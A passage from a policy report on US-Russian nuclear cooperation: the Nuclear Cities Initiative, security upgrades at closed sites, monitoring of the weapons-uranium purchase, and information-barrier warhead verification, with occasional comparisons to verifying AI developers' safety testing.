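A later audit of the sister programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, shows why such figures need checking. The Department of Energy claimed to have engaged nearly 17,000 scientists in Russia and other countries by April 2007, but the total included people with no weapons experience, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008). The department agreed to document the scientists' backgrounds more carefully but rejected a recommendation to reassess whether the programme was still necessary.

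The initiative's defenders blame its poor results partly on a lack of money. Department officials once thought it might receive $600 million over five years, but it got only a small fraction of that. Sharon Weiner, who worked on the programme with a team from Princeton University, is quoted in the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Opening the Closed Cities of the Soviet Union* (2010) as saying that it gets "kind of a bum rap". Carnegie, a foundation, had reason to look for successes because it gave about $768,000 to the advisory council that first proposed the initiative, but it concedes that the programme failed at its stated aims.

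More money might not have been enough, because some hosts did not want many of their staff to leave weapons work. Sokova told Carnegie that senior managers in Snezhinsk wanted no more than 15 percent of their workforce in civilian activities because they feared that weapons designers would lose their skills. An employee there said the director's attitude was to let Sarov convert first.

One of the more durable results was a small research centre in Sarov that studied how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy was reluctant to pay for it at first because it was not a business. The centre outlasted the initiative by winning grants from American foundations, and in 2010 it was still an independent organisation operating inside a closed city.

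### An American company that needed no aid

The most successful business that GAO saw in the nuclear cities had received no American government money. A large US computer company had started hiring in Sarov in the early to mid-1990s at the suggestion of a Russian-speaking employee who knew what the scientists could do. In about seven years, the operation grew from fewer than 10 former weapons scientists to about 100. They had left the weapons institute to work full-time for up to three times their old pay. The institute owned part of the operation, so it stood to gain if the business succeeded.

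GAO did not name the company, but it was almost certainly Intel. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Announces $1 Million For New “Outside Technopark” In Sarov*, Intel set up a small software operation in the city in 1993 and later had more than 100 full-time employees there. GAO also lists Intel among the companies whose officials it consulted.

These 100 scientists had left weapons work, and a paying business wanted what they produced. The same was not true of most of the computing centre's staff. But the company had an easier task, because it could pick people with mathematical skills it already needed and had no duty to find work for the rest of the city. Elizabeth Turpen, a former Senate aide, told Carnegie that the people who worried the US government most included specialists in nuclear triggers. Their skills would be useful to a government trying to build a bomb, but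 probably not to a software company.

The company's official in charge of Sarov still saw some use in government help. Getting into the city regularly had been difficult, though it was becoming easier, and he thought the initiative could help by keeping channels open to Minatom and the city authorities. He also suggested that it match Russian research skills to the needs of Western companies rather than try to start new businesses in the cities.

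Sarov tried several times to set up business parks inside the closed area, but the difficulty of getting in put off most investors. So the city later decided to build one just outside the fence, with Intel as the first tenant. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American nonprofit) and a Russian telecommunications company each put in $1 million. The park's managers projected 2,000 new jobs within six years.

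Intel's experience suggests that a closed site can tolerate foreigners for a long time if both sides profit, but it does not show that the site would let them check anything. Intel needed good software, which it could test without knowing what its programmers' former colleagues were doing behind the second fence.

### Did the money subsidise weapons scientists?

Most of the scientists the initiative paid still worked on weapons, so it was in effect topping up their Russian government salaries. The US State and Defense Departments had spent more in the same way through other programmes, putting over $40 million since 1994 into research projects involving the three cities' weapons institutes. A critic could reasonably say that the United States was helping Russia keep a nuclear workforce it could not otherwise afford. According to Turpen, some members of Congress also worried that connecting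 the scientists to the internet would let them moonlight for countries like Iran.

In *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a book he edited, Hecker (2016) gives "a resounding, 'No!'" to the question of whether it would have been better to leave Russia to deal with its decaying nuclear complex alone. He thinks nuclear war with Russia had become much less likely by the 1990s, while the theft or sale of nuclear material and expertise had become much more likely. If he is right, it could still make sense to pay a scientist who also designed Russian warheads, because the aim was to stop him from designing warheads for anyone else.

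Hecker also points out that nobody stole or sold a nuclear weapon, and that little material or know-how was lost. It is hard to know how much the aid had to do with this. Sokova finds it hard to imagine the weapons designers selling to a rogue state even at the worst moment. She thinks the extreme scenarios were very unlikely because the designers were still working in the closed cities, though she accepts that less desperation meant less risk. Later, the price of oil rose and Russia could pay its own scientists. By 2010 a junior scientist at some of the facilities was earning $1,000 a month, up from $50 or $100.

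The Nuclear Cities Initiative was too small to have done much to rescue the weapons complex or keep its staff honest. By the end of 2000 it had spent $4.7 million in Russia, or about $39 for each of the 122,000 people who worked in the main nuclear enterprises of the ten cities. That was less than one month's pay for an average warhead assembly worker.

A government that paid for safety research at a foreign AI company would face the same criticism and have a weaker answer to it, because the leading developers and their researchers are not short of money. The researchers could still use what they learned to build more capable models.

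### Trust between scientists and between governments

Participants often defend the cooperation by saying that working together taught former enemies to trust each other. Much of the evidence is in *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume book that Hecker edited, with accounts from about 100 American and Russian participants. The book covers all the direct work between the two countries' weapons laboratories, which began in 1992. The initiative began six years later, so at least some of the trust that its supporters credit it with building already existed.

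Like Hecker, the contributors are hardly neutral, and participants who disliked the work may not have written a chapter. The reviewers were also close to the subject. Bunn (2016), who had helped shape the early cooperation as a government adviser, describes the scientists as working "to save the world" in a review also titled *Doomed to Cooperate*, though he admits this is a slight overstatement. The actions of the scientists and their hosts are therefore better evidence than their later accounts of each other.

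The scientists began with joint basic research, such as experiments on extremely strong magnetic fields. Meanwhile the effort to improve security at Russian nuclear sites was moving at what Bunn calls "a glacial pace". In 1994 the same scientists installed modern security and accounting systems in a few buildings and started to plan the same for the whole complex. *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016) describes how the Russian navy later admitted staff from the American weapons laboratories to sites where it stored nuclear warheads. The navy limited their number and made them promise not to discuss the work, even with colleagues at home.

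Russia let the Americans in partly because it needed the help, but trust seems to have mattered too. The admiral who let them in was taking a serious risk, and it is hard to believe that he would have taken it with strangers. The Russians also opened their more sensitive sites only after years of work on less sensitive subjects, which supports the participants' account.

Hecker goes further and says that each side gained confidence in the safety and security of the other's nuclear stockpile. The Americans had direct evidence where they had helped install the locks and alarms, but elsewhere they had to rely partly on their opinion of the Russians they knew.

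Trust between the scientists also depended on their governments. *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe*, from CISAC, a Stanford University centre for security research, describes how the first Bush administration tried to put Russia at ease. For example, it removed nuclear weapons from the navy's surface ships. In Russia, Mikhailov became minister of atomic energy and used his position to protect his scientists' work with the Americans. Some of the political trust therefore came before the friendships and made them possible.

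Contact could also confirm a government's suspicions. Luongo, who founded the advisory council behind the initiative, told Carnegie that it had received regular statistics on Sarov that "the CIA would have paid a fortune for". He meant this as praise for the programme's openness, but a Russian security officer could have cited it as a reason to shut the programme down. Pavel Podvig, a Russian researcher, recalls critics in Russia saying the Americans wanted to take control of the country's nuclear arsenal.

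Personal standing helped little once the security service had tightened its control. Hecker had as many friends in the closed cities as any American, but on one trip the Russians refused to let him into one, apparently because US embassy officials had hastily joined his party.

The clearest test came after the crisis in Ukraine began in February 2014, when both governments refused to authorise meetings between their nuclear weapons scientists and stopped them from attending each other's conferences. Hecker still wrote of a "reservoir of trust and good will" between the two scientific communities, and he may well have been right. But the former directors of Russia's two main weapons laboratories, who were supposed to co-edit *Doomed to Cooperate* with him, told him in 2015 that political circumstances "would no longer allow" a joint book. They planned a separate Russian edition with their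 own introductions.

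## Inspecting Russian uranium and plutonium sites without seeing everything

While the Nuclear Cities Initiative was looking for jobs for weapons scientists, two other American programmes in the same group of closed cities had specific things to check. One paid for locks, alarms and fences around nuclear material, so its managers needed to know what they were protecting. The other bought uranium taken from Russian warheads, and the American government wanted evidence that it was weapons uranium. Russia kept the security programme out of most of its weapons buildings for years, but it let monitors from the purchase programme return several times a year until the last of the uranium was gone.

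### The buildings that stayed shut

The US Department of Energy estimated that Russia had 603 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium at risk of theft. Eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. The department began helping Russia protect this material in 1993, and in 1995 it set up a formal programme called Material Protection, Control and Accounting. Its teams started with simple measures such as bricking up windows and fitting stronger doors, then added cameras, motion detectors and computerised inventories. At the Mayak plant in Ozersk, the programme laid interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium.

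By February 2001 the department had found 252 buildings that needed better security, and GAO reported that American teams could not enter 104 of them. The teams could enter all 36 buildings where the Russian navy kept reactor fuel and all but 11 of the 89 civilian buildings, but Russia kept them out of 93 of the 127 buildings in its nuclear weapons complex. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) put the number of closed buildings in the complex at 98 out of 133, almost the same proportion.

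In September 2001 the department signed an access agreement with Minatom. It specified which Americans could visit, how often and for how long, but it didn't give them access to any more buildings, and in some cases it made access harder. In July 2002 Minatom cited the agreement as a reason to keep GAO's auditors out of two sites, because their names were not on the list. A permit agreement for an AI site would have to name the rooms and records that visitors may see, as well as the visitors.

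Department officials told GAO that their teams needed to get inside buildings to confirm what kind of material each one held, design a system to suit it, check that the Russians had installed the equipment properly, and make sure the Russians kept using it as intended.

The programme's failures suggest that the officials were right. At Tomsk-7 (now Seversk), a team did not verify what it was protecting and installed security systems around material that posed little danger if stolen. At Sarov, the Americans gave the Russians equipment to install in buildings that the team could not enter, and the department's reviewers judged that the risk of theft remained high. The department also spent about $1 million on a building in Snezhinsk that no one from the programme had ever entered.

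### Photographs, a single visitor and a signed statement

In September 1999 the department suspended new work at Sarov, Snezhinsk and the four plants that assembled and dismantled warheads, because its teams could not get in. In January 2000 it offered a compromise. It still preferred to send its teams in, but if a site refused, it could accept some combination of photographs and video from before and after the work, a visual inspection by one member of the American team, and written certificates from the site's director. It would pay only after receiving the assurances specified in the contract.

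Suppose the contract was for a steel door, cameras and an alarm on a plutonium store. Photographs of the bare room would help the Americans choose the equipment, and later photographs would show it in place. But the photographs would not show that the containers held plutonium or that the alarm was connected to anything. Dishonest staff could photograph a different room, leave a second entrance out of the frame or take the cameras down afterwards. The Americans could ask for an unbroken video that began outside the building and showed each camera's serial number, but the managers of a secret site might well refuse to film its approaches.

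A visitor can look behind the door and ask someone to set off the alarm, which makes it harder for the host to hide missing equipment. But the visitor comes on an agreed day, so the staff can have everything switched on. Without a radiation detector, the visitor cannot tell whether a sealed container holds plutonium or is empty. And if the host later disputes what a lone visitor saw, no second American can confirm it.

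The director's certificate can cover the months when no American is at the site, but it is also the easiest assurance to fake, because the director only has to sign it. It lets the Americans hold a named person responsible for a false statement, but only if they have another way to discover that the statement is false.

A truthful certificate that equipment has been installed can still mislead, because staff may not be using the equipment properly. GAO's auditors visited nine sites where the programme had installed equipment and found problems at three. One site had left the gate to its central store open and unattended so that employees would not have to use the combination lock. At another, the auditors set off the metal detectors on their way in and the guards did nothing. A third had received heavy metal containers that could be bolted to the floor, but some were empty and the staff were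 keeping nuclear material in the old ones. The directors of all three sites could have truthfully certified that the equipment was there, with photographs as evidence.

The department also relied partly on records, even at sites it could enter. It paid some sites to report how well their equipment was working, including the detectors that check people for nuclear material as they leave. Such a record can show that a detector was switched on, but not that everybody used that exit. The Livermore laboratory designed a fuller scorecard with 30 elements, but the department found it too complex to use. The department's review panel generally worked from project files and meetings with the American installers rather than visiting Russia.

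By early 2003 the department had used the substitutes for only one building, in Snezhinsk. Its staff assessed the weak points of one part of the building from video and photographs. They had access to the rest, which must have made the pictures easier to judge.

The US Defense Department had a worse experience with unsupported statements. Starting in 1997, it delivered 123 kilometres of fencing for Russian warhead storage sites. In spring 2002 the Russian Ministry of Defence said it had put up 42 kilometres but would not say where, and it had given no newer figure by the end of the year. The Americans refused to pay for installing fences they were not allowed to see.

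The Energy Department also proposed moving material in the weapons complex into new buildings instead of sending visitors into the old ones. It had already built one new store at a civilian plant in Novosibirsk to replace nine dilapidated buildings. In the weapons complex, Americans could in theory have designed and inspected a new building before any secret material went into it. By 2003 the two sides had agreed in principle to do this for at least one site but had not started building.

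These substitutes worked better because the host and the visitor mostly wanted the same thing. A Russian site might have put American cameras to some other use, but faking a lock on its plutonium would have hurt Russia first. An AI developer that had skipped a safety test would have a much stronger motive to fake the evidence, so a photograph or a signed statement from its managers should count for less.

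The Americans never found a lasting answer to their fourth question, whether the sites would keep using the equipment. Cooperation shrank dramatically after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014, before the work was finished. GAO reported that by 2020 little was known about security at the sites or whether Russia had maintained what the United States had paid for.

### From warhead part to reactor fuel

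Thomas Neff first suggested the uranium purchase in 1991, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013). Under an agreement signed in February 1993, Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sell it as fuel for American power stations.

Only one form of uranium, uranium-235, is useful for bombs. It makes up about 90 percent of weapons uranium and less than 5 percent of ordinary reactor fuel. To turn the weapons uranium into fuel, the Russians diluted it with uranium containing 1.5 percent uranium-235. The 500 tonnes of weapons uranium became 15,259 tonnes of fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* (2013). The Russians therefore added about 29.5 tonnes of the weaker uranium to each tonne of weapons uranium,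 and the fuel averaged about 4.4 percent uranium-235.

A Russian plant could also have made 4.4 percent fuel by enriching natural uranium, so the buyer could not tell from the percentage in the finished fuel whether Russia had given up any weapons material. To check, the Americans had to follow the weapons uranium through four plants, in the closed cities of Seversk, Ozersk, Zelenogorsk and Novouralsk. The Ozersk plant only prepared the uranium, and the other three diluted it.

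*U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement* (Benton, Thomas and colleagues, 1999) is the monitors' own account. Warhead parts arrived at Seversk and Ozersk in sealed containers. The monitors wrote down the serial numbers and measured the uranium through the container wall. They also measured one of the plant's own containers to confirm it was empty. Russian technicians then moved the part into the empty container, and the monitors measured both containers again. This let them follow the uranium without seeing its shape.

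The Russians cut the part into shavings where the monitors couldn't see. The monitors measured the tray of shavings, then watched workers put them into a sealed cabinet and burn them to turn the metal into oxide. The burning took a while, so the monitors put an American seal on the cabinet when they left to do other things. They measured the oxide when it came out, watched it go into chemical purification and recorded the containers that left for the next plant.

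There, workers combined the oxide with fluorine to make a gas, which they could mix in pipes. The American monitors calculated the flow from the gas pressure and the size of the hole in a metal plate inside the pipe. If the Russians had secretly fitted a plate with a smaller hole, the Americans would have overestimated how much weapons uranium was being diluted. So they inspected the plates before installation, sealed the bolts and checked the seals on every visit. They also watched the Russians weigh the cylinders of finished fuel, and copied the plants' accounts to compare at home with what they had seen.

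### Simple instruments and six visits a year

The portable instrument was a gamma-ray detector connected to a laptop. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays at a particular energy, and in a large, uniform sample the rate of those gamma rays is proportional to the percentage of uranium-235. If a 90 percent reference sample produces 900 counts in a given time and an unknown sample produces 450, the unknown sample is about 45 percent uranium-235.

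Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) explains that the designers kept this equipment simple, although they were used to building the most advanced devices they could. It had to be reliable in plants that Americans could rarely visit. Simplicity probably also helped the Russian officials who had to license some of it. The American monitors were not certified to work in the plants, so when GAO audited the arrangement in 1999, Russian technicians were operating the portable detectors. That left some room for tampering, but the Americans had calibrated the detectors and watched the technicians use them.

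The United States could make six visits a year to each plant, each lasting up to five days, with 30 working days' notice. That is about six weeks, close to the 45 days that visitors needed for a permit under the Nuclear Cities Initiative, but these visits were a right set out in a technical annex for each plant. In the 2005 fiscal year the United States made 22 of its 24 allowed visits, according to the programme's fact sheet, *Highly Enriched Uranium Transparency Program*.

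Long notice weakened the monitoring less because the Americans could also check what happened between visits. From August 1996 they had a permanent office in Novouralsk, where two to four monitors at a time could enter the plant every day. Seals showed whether anyone had opened a container while the monitors were away. In 1999 the Americans also began installing equipment that continuously measured the gas in the mixing pipes.

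American monitors had made 385 visits and taken more than 41,000 measurements by the time they finished in October 2013, according to *NIS Observes Final Shipment of LEU from Russian Weapons HEU* (Dwyer, 2014), the record kept by the official who led the programme. The last fuel left St Petersburg on 14 November, The Moscow Times reported in *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal* (2013).

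### What the monitors could not establish

*HEU Transparency Program*, a paper about the Novouralsk office, says the negotiators deliberately avoided the rigid verification of earlier arms control treaties. They called the arrangements "transparency measures". The Americans had no right to see Russia dismantle a warhead.

The Russians did not let American officials watch the parts being cut up, because the parts' shapes were secret. The Americans had been asking to watch since 1996 and suggested covering the parts with a shroud. Mayak was interested in a demonstration, but Minatom had still not approved one in 1999. The Russians could therefore have put a warhead part back into storage and produced a tray of shavings from other uranium. They had plenty of it, with a stock that an American estimate put at 1,270 tonnes at the end of 1994.

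Substituting other uranium for warhead uranium would not have saved Russia any bomb material, because the substitute would also have had to be weapons-grade to pass the measurement. The monitors therefore had much better evidence that Russia was destroying weapons uranium than that it was destroying warheads. Dwyer writes that the monitoring was meant to ensure that all the fuel came from Russian weapons uranium. Livermore goes further and says that it assured both governments the uranium came from dismantled weapons. The monitors' measurements could not support Livermore's claim. To support it, the monitors would have needed to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead part, without learning the part's design.

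Monitoring was also incomplete in the early years. GAO found that about a third of the fuel delivered from 1995 to 1998 had left Russia before monitoring began at the plants concerned. That third was made from 17 tonnes of weapons uranium. The American government had allowed this so that the material could leave Russia quickly while negotiators worked on the details. The decision was sensible because theft was the bigger worry and 17 tonnes was only 3.4 percent of the eventual total.

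Before the continuous monitoring equipment arrived at Novouralsk, the monitors could ask for samples from the mixing pipes only four times a year. By October 1998 Russian technicians had taken and analysed 11 samples while the Americans watched, and had charged $124,391 for the work. All 11 confirmed that weapons uranium was going into the mix. But the plant ran every day, so 11 samples were a small number to base a judgement on.

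American officials told GAO they were confident the Russians were diluting weapons uranium, but would not be "highly confident" about all of the fuel until continuous monitors were running at all three mixing plants. The equipment reached the first plant two years late, partly because the Russians worried about how the Americans would use the data. The third plant got it in the 2005 fiscal year. The programme said it had monitored the dilution of 261.7 tonnes by the end of 2005, more than half of the total, but that figure seems to include the early deliveries that nobody monitored.

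The continuous monitors were designed to measure the amount of uranium to within 20 percent. On 30 tonnes a year, that error would be 6 tonnes, enough for about 240 warheads. The monitors provided good evidence that the uranium was being diluted, but the Americans also needed the weights, seals and accounts to determine exact quantities.

In 1997 the monitors found that one cylinder of fuel did not meet the terms of the agreement, and the State Department refused to accept it. USEC, the American company that bought the fuel, eventually paid for the cylinder under a separate commercial deal. Russia lost little, and the main programme continued.

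### What the Russians could see in America

Russia, for its part, worried that the United States might buy the fuel cheaply, enrich it again and put it into American warheads. *Status of highly enriched uranium (HEU) purchase agreements and HEU transparency implementation*, an early paper, shows that the two sides addressed this from the beginning. Russian monitors could visit the Ohio enrichment plant that first received the uranium, later a plant in Kentucky, and the factories that made it into fuel.

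The Russians made much less use of these rights than the Americans did. Minatom officials visited American plants seven times from 1996 to 1998, while the Americans made 50 visits to Russia between February 1996 and March 1999. The Russians had less to find out because the United States no longer needed new weapons uranium, and the Ohio plant's licence prohibited it from making any out of the Russian fuel.

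Russia's rights continued after the Americans had received all the uranium they had bought. *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia* (Thomas, 2013) describes the closing rules, which the two sides signed in February 2013. Each American plant had to send a letter at least 90 days before it finished with the Russian uranium and another within 15 days afterwards. Russia's state nuclear corporation, the successor to Minatom, would get the final documents within 60 days and could make a last visit to each plant. It would then have 75 days to ask questions, and the arrangements would end only if it raised no issues. The Americans expected some of the uranium to remain at the fuel factories until 2015, so these duties would continue for more than a year after their own visits to Russia ended.

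### Why the uranium monitors kept getting in

Money is the most obvious explanation. Russia expected to earn about $12 billion from the sale, and its final estimate was about $13 billion, whereas the Nuclear Cities Initiative had spent less than $5 million in Russia by the end of 2000. The Russian seller was also a commercial arm of Minatom, which ran the plants and negotiated the monitoring, so an official who blocked the visits would have put Minatom's own sales at risk. Under the Nuclear Cities Initiative, the security service could refuse a permit without losing anything.

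The best evidence for this explanation comes from late 1996. In October, Russia agreed to a list of stronger measures, including the portable detectors, the continuous monitors and access to the rooms where warhead parts arrived. In December, USEC advanced Russia $100 million against future deliveries. By February 1998, the Department of Energy reported that Russia had carried out 95 percent of the measures linked to the payment.

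But payment on delivery did not guarantee access. USEC paid for the early fuel even though nobody had monitored it. Russia suspended deliveries from August 1998 to March 1999, partly in a dispute over what it would receive for the natural uranium in the fuel, but it does not seem to have suspended the visits. The Americans visited Seversk and Zelenogorsk six times each in 1998, the maximum, and three times each in the first seven months of 1999. Minatom may still have expected the money, or it may have seen the visits as a separate obligation.

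The security programme fits less well with the theory that payment secures access. It had spent about $601 million by February 2001, according to GAO's testimony to the Senate, and it offered to pay Sarov and Snezhinsk once they had provided assurances. Neither had reached an agreement on those terms by then. Payments of this size were evidently not enough to gain entry to the most secret buildings.

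That points to the second explanation, that uranium is easy to measure without revealing much. Everyone already knew that weapons uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, so a reading of 90 percent told the Americans nothing about how the warhead worked. The agreement gave them the right to monitor only this percentage. The security teams, by contrast, needed to know what was in each building and how a thief might get at it, which are among the things a security officer most wants to hide.

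In the uranium programme, too, the Russians let the monitors watch the shavings burn and the gas mix, but did not let them watch the cutting of parts that still had a secret shape. This arrangement would be hard to copy at an AI company, where the result of a dangerous-capability test may itself be secret.

Easy measurement doesn't fully explain why Russian hosts admitted Americans, though, because some did so without it. The Russian navy asked the US Energy Department for help with security at 36 of its nuclear warhead sites, and by January 2003 the department had installed improvements at 33. The Russian Ministry of Defence also had warheads to protect, but it let the Americans into only two sites, for demonstrations. Neither of the American departments involved needed to enter the bunkers. The navy seems to have been more open mainly because it wanted the help.

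Reciprocity has the weakest direct evidence of the three. The Russians seldom used their rights, and the stronger measures of 1996 came with a payment. The two governments revised the annexes for the American plants and for Novouralsk on the same day that December, so Russia may have gained something from the American revisions as well. But reciprocal visits did not open the dismantlement plants. Minatom said access to them would have to wait for a separate arms control agreement.

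Still, the Russians' right to visit American plants was useful even if they rarely used it, because a Minatom official could cite it when a suspicious colleague questioned American visits. Officials defending visits under the security programme had no such argument. Participants in a discussion published by the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, generally agreed that Russian officials had never liked that programme's site visits, and some suggested a more reciprocal approach.

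Minatom seems to have accepted closer monitoring for the money, and to have been able to do so because the measurements revealed so little. Reciprocity probably made the arrangement easier to defend. The monitors were also lucky to finish in October 2013, four months before the crisis in Ukraine began. Nobody knows whether the Russians would have kept letting them in after that.

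## Measuring a nuclear warhead without learning its design

The uranium monitors could measure what was in a sealed container, but could not show whether it had come from a warhead. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that past arms control treaties mostly avoided this problem by limiting missiles and bombers, which are much easier to count. A treaty that covered stored warheads could not avoid it. If a country promised to dismantle 1,000 warheads, an inspector would need to know that the host had not sent dummies to the plant and hidden the real ones elsewhere.

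The host can't let the inspector look inside a warhead. A rival that learned its shape, mass and composition could work out how well it performs, and a country without nuclear weapons could use the same facts to build one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so a host that showed its inspectors too much might violate that treaty while trying to comply with another.

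### A sealed detector and three lights

The usual solution is an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows only what the parties have agreed to reveal. Starting in 1997, specialists from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, worked on one for plutonium from weapons. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) explains the design.

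Before any inspection, the two sides agree on which properties to check and on a threshold for each. In this project, the container had to hold plutonium, the plutonium had to be weapons-grade (with less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239), and its mass had to exceed an agreed minimum.

Staff put the sealed container into a shielded chamber. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which show what kinds of plutonium are present. Another counts neutrons, and a computer combines both readings to calculate the mass. It then compares each result with its threshold and switches on a green or a red light. The computer has no hard drive and keeps the readings only in memory that goes blank without power. If anyone tries to get into the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

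Suppose the minimum is 2 kilograms and the container holds 3.5 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector sees three green lights, and she would see the same three if the container held 2.1 or 5 kilograms.

Thresholds that protect secrets but still give inspectors useful evidence are difficult to set. For a demonstration in 2000, American scientists set the minimum plutonium mass at 500 grams, because the United States had already disclosed that every plutonium core in its arsenal weighed at least that much. A green light therefore revealed nothing new about the weight of American cores. But a dishonest host could get a green light with 501 grams of weapons-grade plutonium in any form and keep the rest of the warhead. An AI developer that agreed to a threshold on a dangerous-capability test would have the same difficulty, since a visitor would learn nothing from a threshold that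 every model passes, even though it would protect the secret.

### How much the lights can reveal

A light that can be red or green carries at most one bit of information. A set of *k* such readings has 2^*k* possible patterns, so someone who sees only the display can sort the possible warhead designs into at most 2^*k* groups, which amounts to *k* bits. Three lights reveal at most three bits per container, and inspecting ten containers reveals at most 30. The real figure is usually much lower, because an inspector who expected green learns very little from seeing it.

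The limit holds even if the inspector picks each question after seeing the previous answer. It also holds if somebody has rigged the device, but the 30 bits could then reveal information the host hadn't agreed to share. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, warn that a dishonest inspector could supply a device whose pass or fail results answered a different question without the host knowing. Thirty bits would be enough to record two dimensions of a warhead, each to within one part in 32,768. The host therefore has to control the questions as well as the number of answers.

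An inspector could also learn about a warhead's design by combining many measurements that each reveal little. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, studied a detector that gives a single number for all the X-rays that get through an object. In computer simulations, they reconstructed spheres with up to three layers from 1,030 such numbers, despite 1 percent noise. They assumed perfectly round objects with known centres and left out a foil that real inspections would use to disguise the readings. A real warhead would be much harder to reconstruct, but a host should still limit how many measurements an inspector can make.

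The *k*-bit limit applies only to the display. A rigged device could also send out the measurements by radio, sound or infrared light. It could also use the timing of its answers. If the light could come on at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, each answer could carry ten extra bits. A device that the inspector took home could hold the entire measurement in a hidden memory chip. The designers therefore specified metal shielding, one-way data links and memory that goes blank, and the small number of lights limits what the inspector can learn only if those protections work.

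### Certification and authentication

*Information barriers and authentication* sets out two requirements for such a device. Classified information must not reach the inspector, and the inspector must be confident that the lights accurately describe the object. The host's check that nothing leaks is called certification, and the inspector's check that the device reports accurately is called authentication.

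It is hard for both the host and the inspector to trust the measuring device, because whoever last had it could have altered it. The inspector's main fear is a hidden switch that would let the host make a fake warhead pass. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (Pitts, 2009) points out that "the information barrier protects the switch", since the inspector can't check the device's pass/fail lights against the raw data. Testing the device beforehand is not enough, because the host could leave the switch off until the real inspection.

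Most projects have concluded that the host would supply the equipment, according to Philippe and colleagues. This makes certification fairly easy but authentication extremely difficult, especially since the inspector can't take the device apart after it has handled secret data.

They suggest that the inspector could instead supply a device that the two sides use only once. The host would measure the warheads with it inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and commit to the results so that nobody could change them later. He would then keep the device, take it apart if he wished, and release the results once satisfied that it did only what the inspector had claimed. This protects the host well, but a host who knew that his warheads had failed could claim to have found something suspicious and refuse to release the results.

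In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) describe another approach, in which the inspector supplies *n* copies and the host takes apart all but two. They put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten copies, which is the chance that two rigged copies would both survive. If the inspector needed only one rigged copy, to hide a transmitter for example, it would survive 2/*n* of the time, or 20 percent for ten copies. A cautious host might want a hundred copies, which would lower that chance to 2 percent.

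### The Trilateral Initiative

The three-light design came from the Trilateral Initiative, a project that ran from 1996 to 2002. It was meant to let the IAEA check plutonium that Russia and the United States had permanently removed from their weapons programmes. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout, recounts its history in *The Trilateral Initiative*.

The three parties considered trying to confirm that an object was a warhead, or even following warheads from the missile to the dismantlement plant. They settled for an easier arrangement, in which inspectors would accept plutonium in secret shapes without trying to establish that it came from a weapon. Even a perfect device would therefore not have shown whether the plutonium came from a weapon, just as the uranium monitors could not show this for uranium.

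On 16 August 2000, Russian officials watched a demonstration of a similar device at Los Alamos. The demonstration was not formally part of the initiative, but many of the same people took part. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that the Americans measured a real pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, and confirmed, without releasing classified information, that it had the declared properties. The device checked six properties, including the plutonium's age and whether the object was symmetrical. The demonstration was good evidence that an information barrier could work on a real weapon part. The Russians still had to take the Americans' word that the object was a pit, because other pieces of plutonium could have had all six properties.

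The weapons institute in Sarov later built its own version for the three original properties, under a contract with the American laboratories. The Russians showed it to American observers over three days in June 2009 (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, *AVNG System Demonstration*, 2010). The device was in a secure area, so the Americans sat in a conference room outside. The Russians filmed the measurements each morning, and the Americans watched the video in the afternoon.

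The Americans needed to know that they weren't watching an old recording. They telephoned the operators during the measurements with requests such as "smile and wave at the camera", and each day they handed over an item the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, to appear in the video. They also chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next. Once, they asked the operators to calibrate the device with an empty container, and it correctly reported a failure. These safeguards were much stronger than the photographs and directors' certificates that the American security programme had been willing to accept from Russian sites.

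A fresh video could still show a rigged device. The Americans' confidence in the device came from several years of joint design work and from its open mode, in which it displayed its full readings for plutonium samples of known weight and composition. Because a device could be rigged to work correctly only in open mode, the designers used two computers, one to control the mode and one to make the measurements. Data could pass only from the measuring computer to the control computer, so the measuring computer could not detect which mode was on. The observers could not go in and check the wiring, however. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG Authentication Features*, count the two-computer design among many layers of evidence and accept that no such system will generally give absolute confidence.

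Secrecy also made the equipment harder to repair. Langner and colleagues report that two earlier American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic data. The engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. They later suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, connected by a one-way link to reassure the inspector that the host was not using it to tamper with the device.

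By November 2001 Russia and the United States had nearly finished negotiating a model inspection agreement. But Shea writes that the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors, and a separate plutonium deal had already drawn attention away. In 2002 the parties declared the project a success and closed it, and neither government later signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA.

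In their final report, they said they had found no technical problem that would prevent inspections. That was rather optimistic, since the Russians did not demonstrate a complete device until seven years later. But the project seems to have ended for political reasons, before technical problems could stop it.

### A British weapons site with Norwegian inspectors

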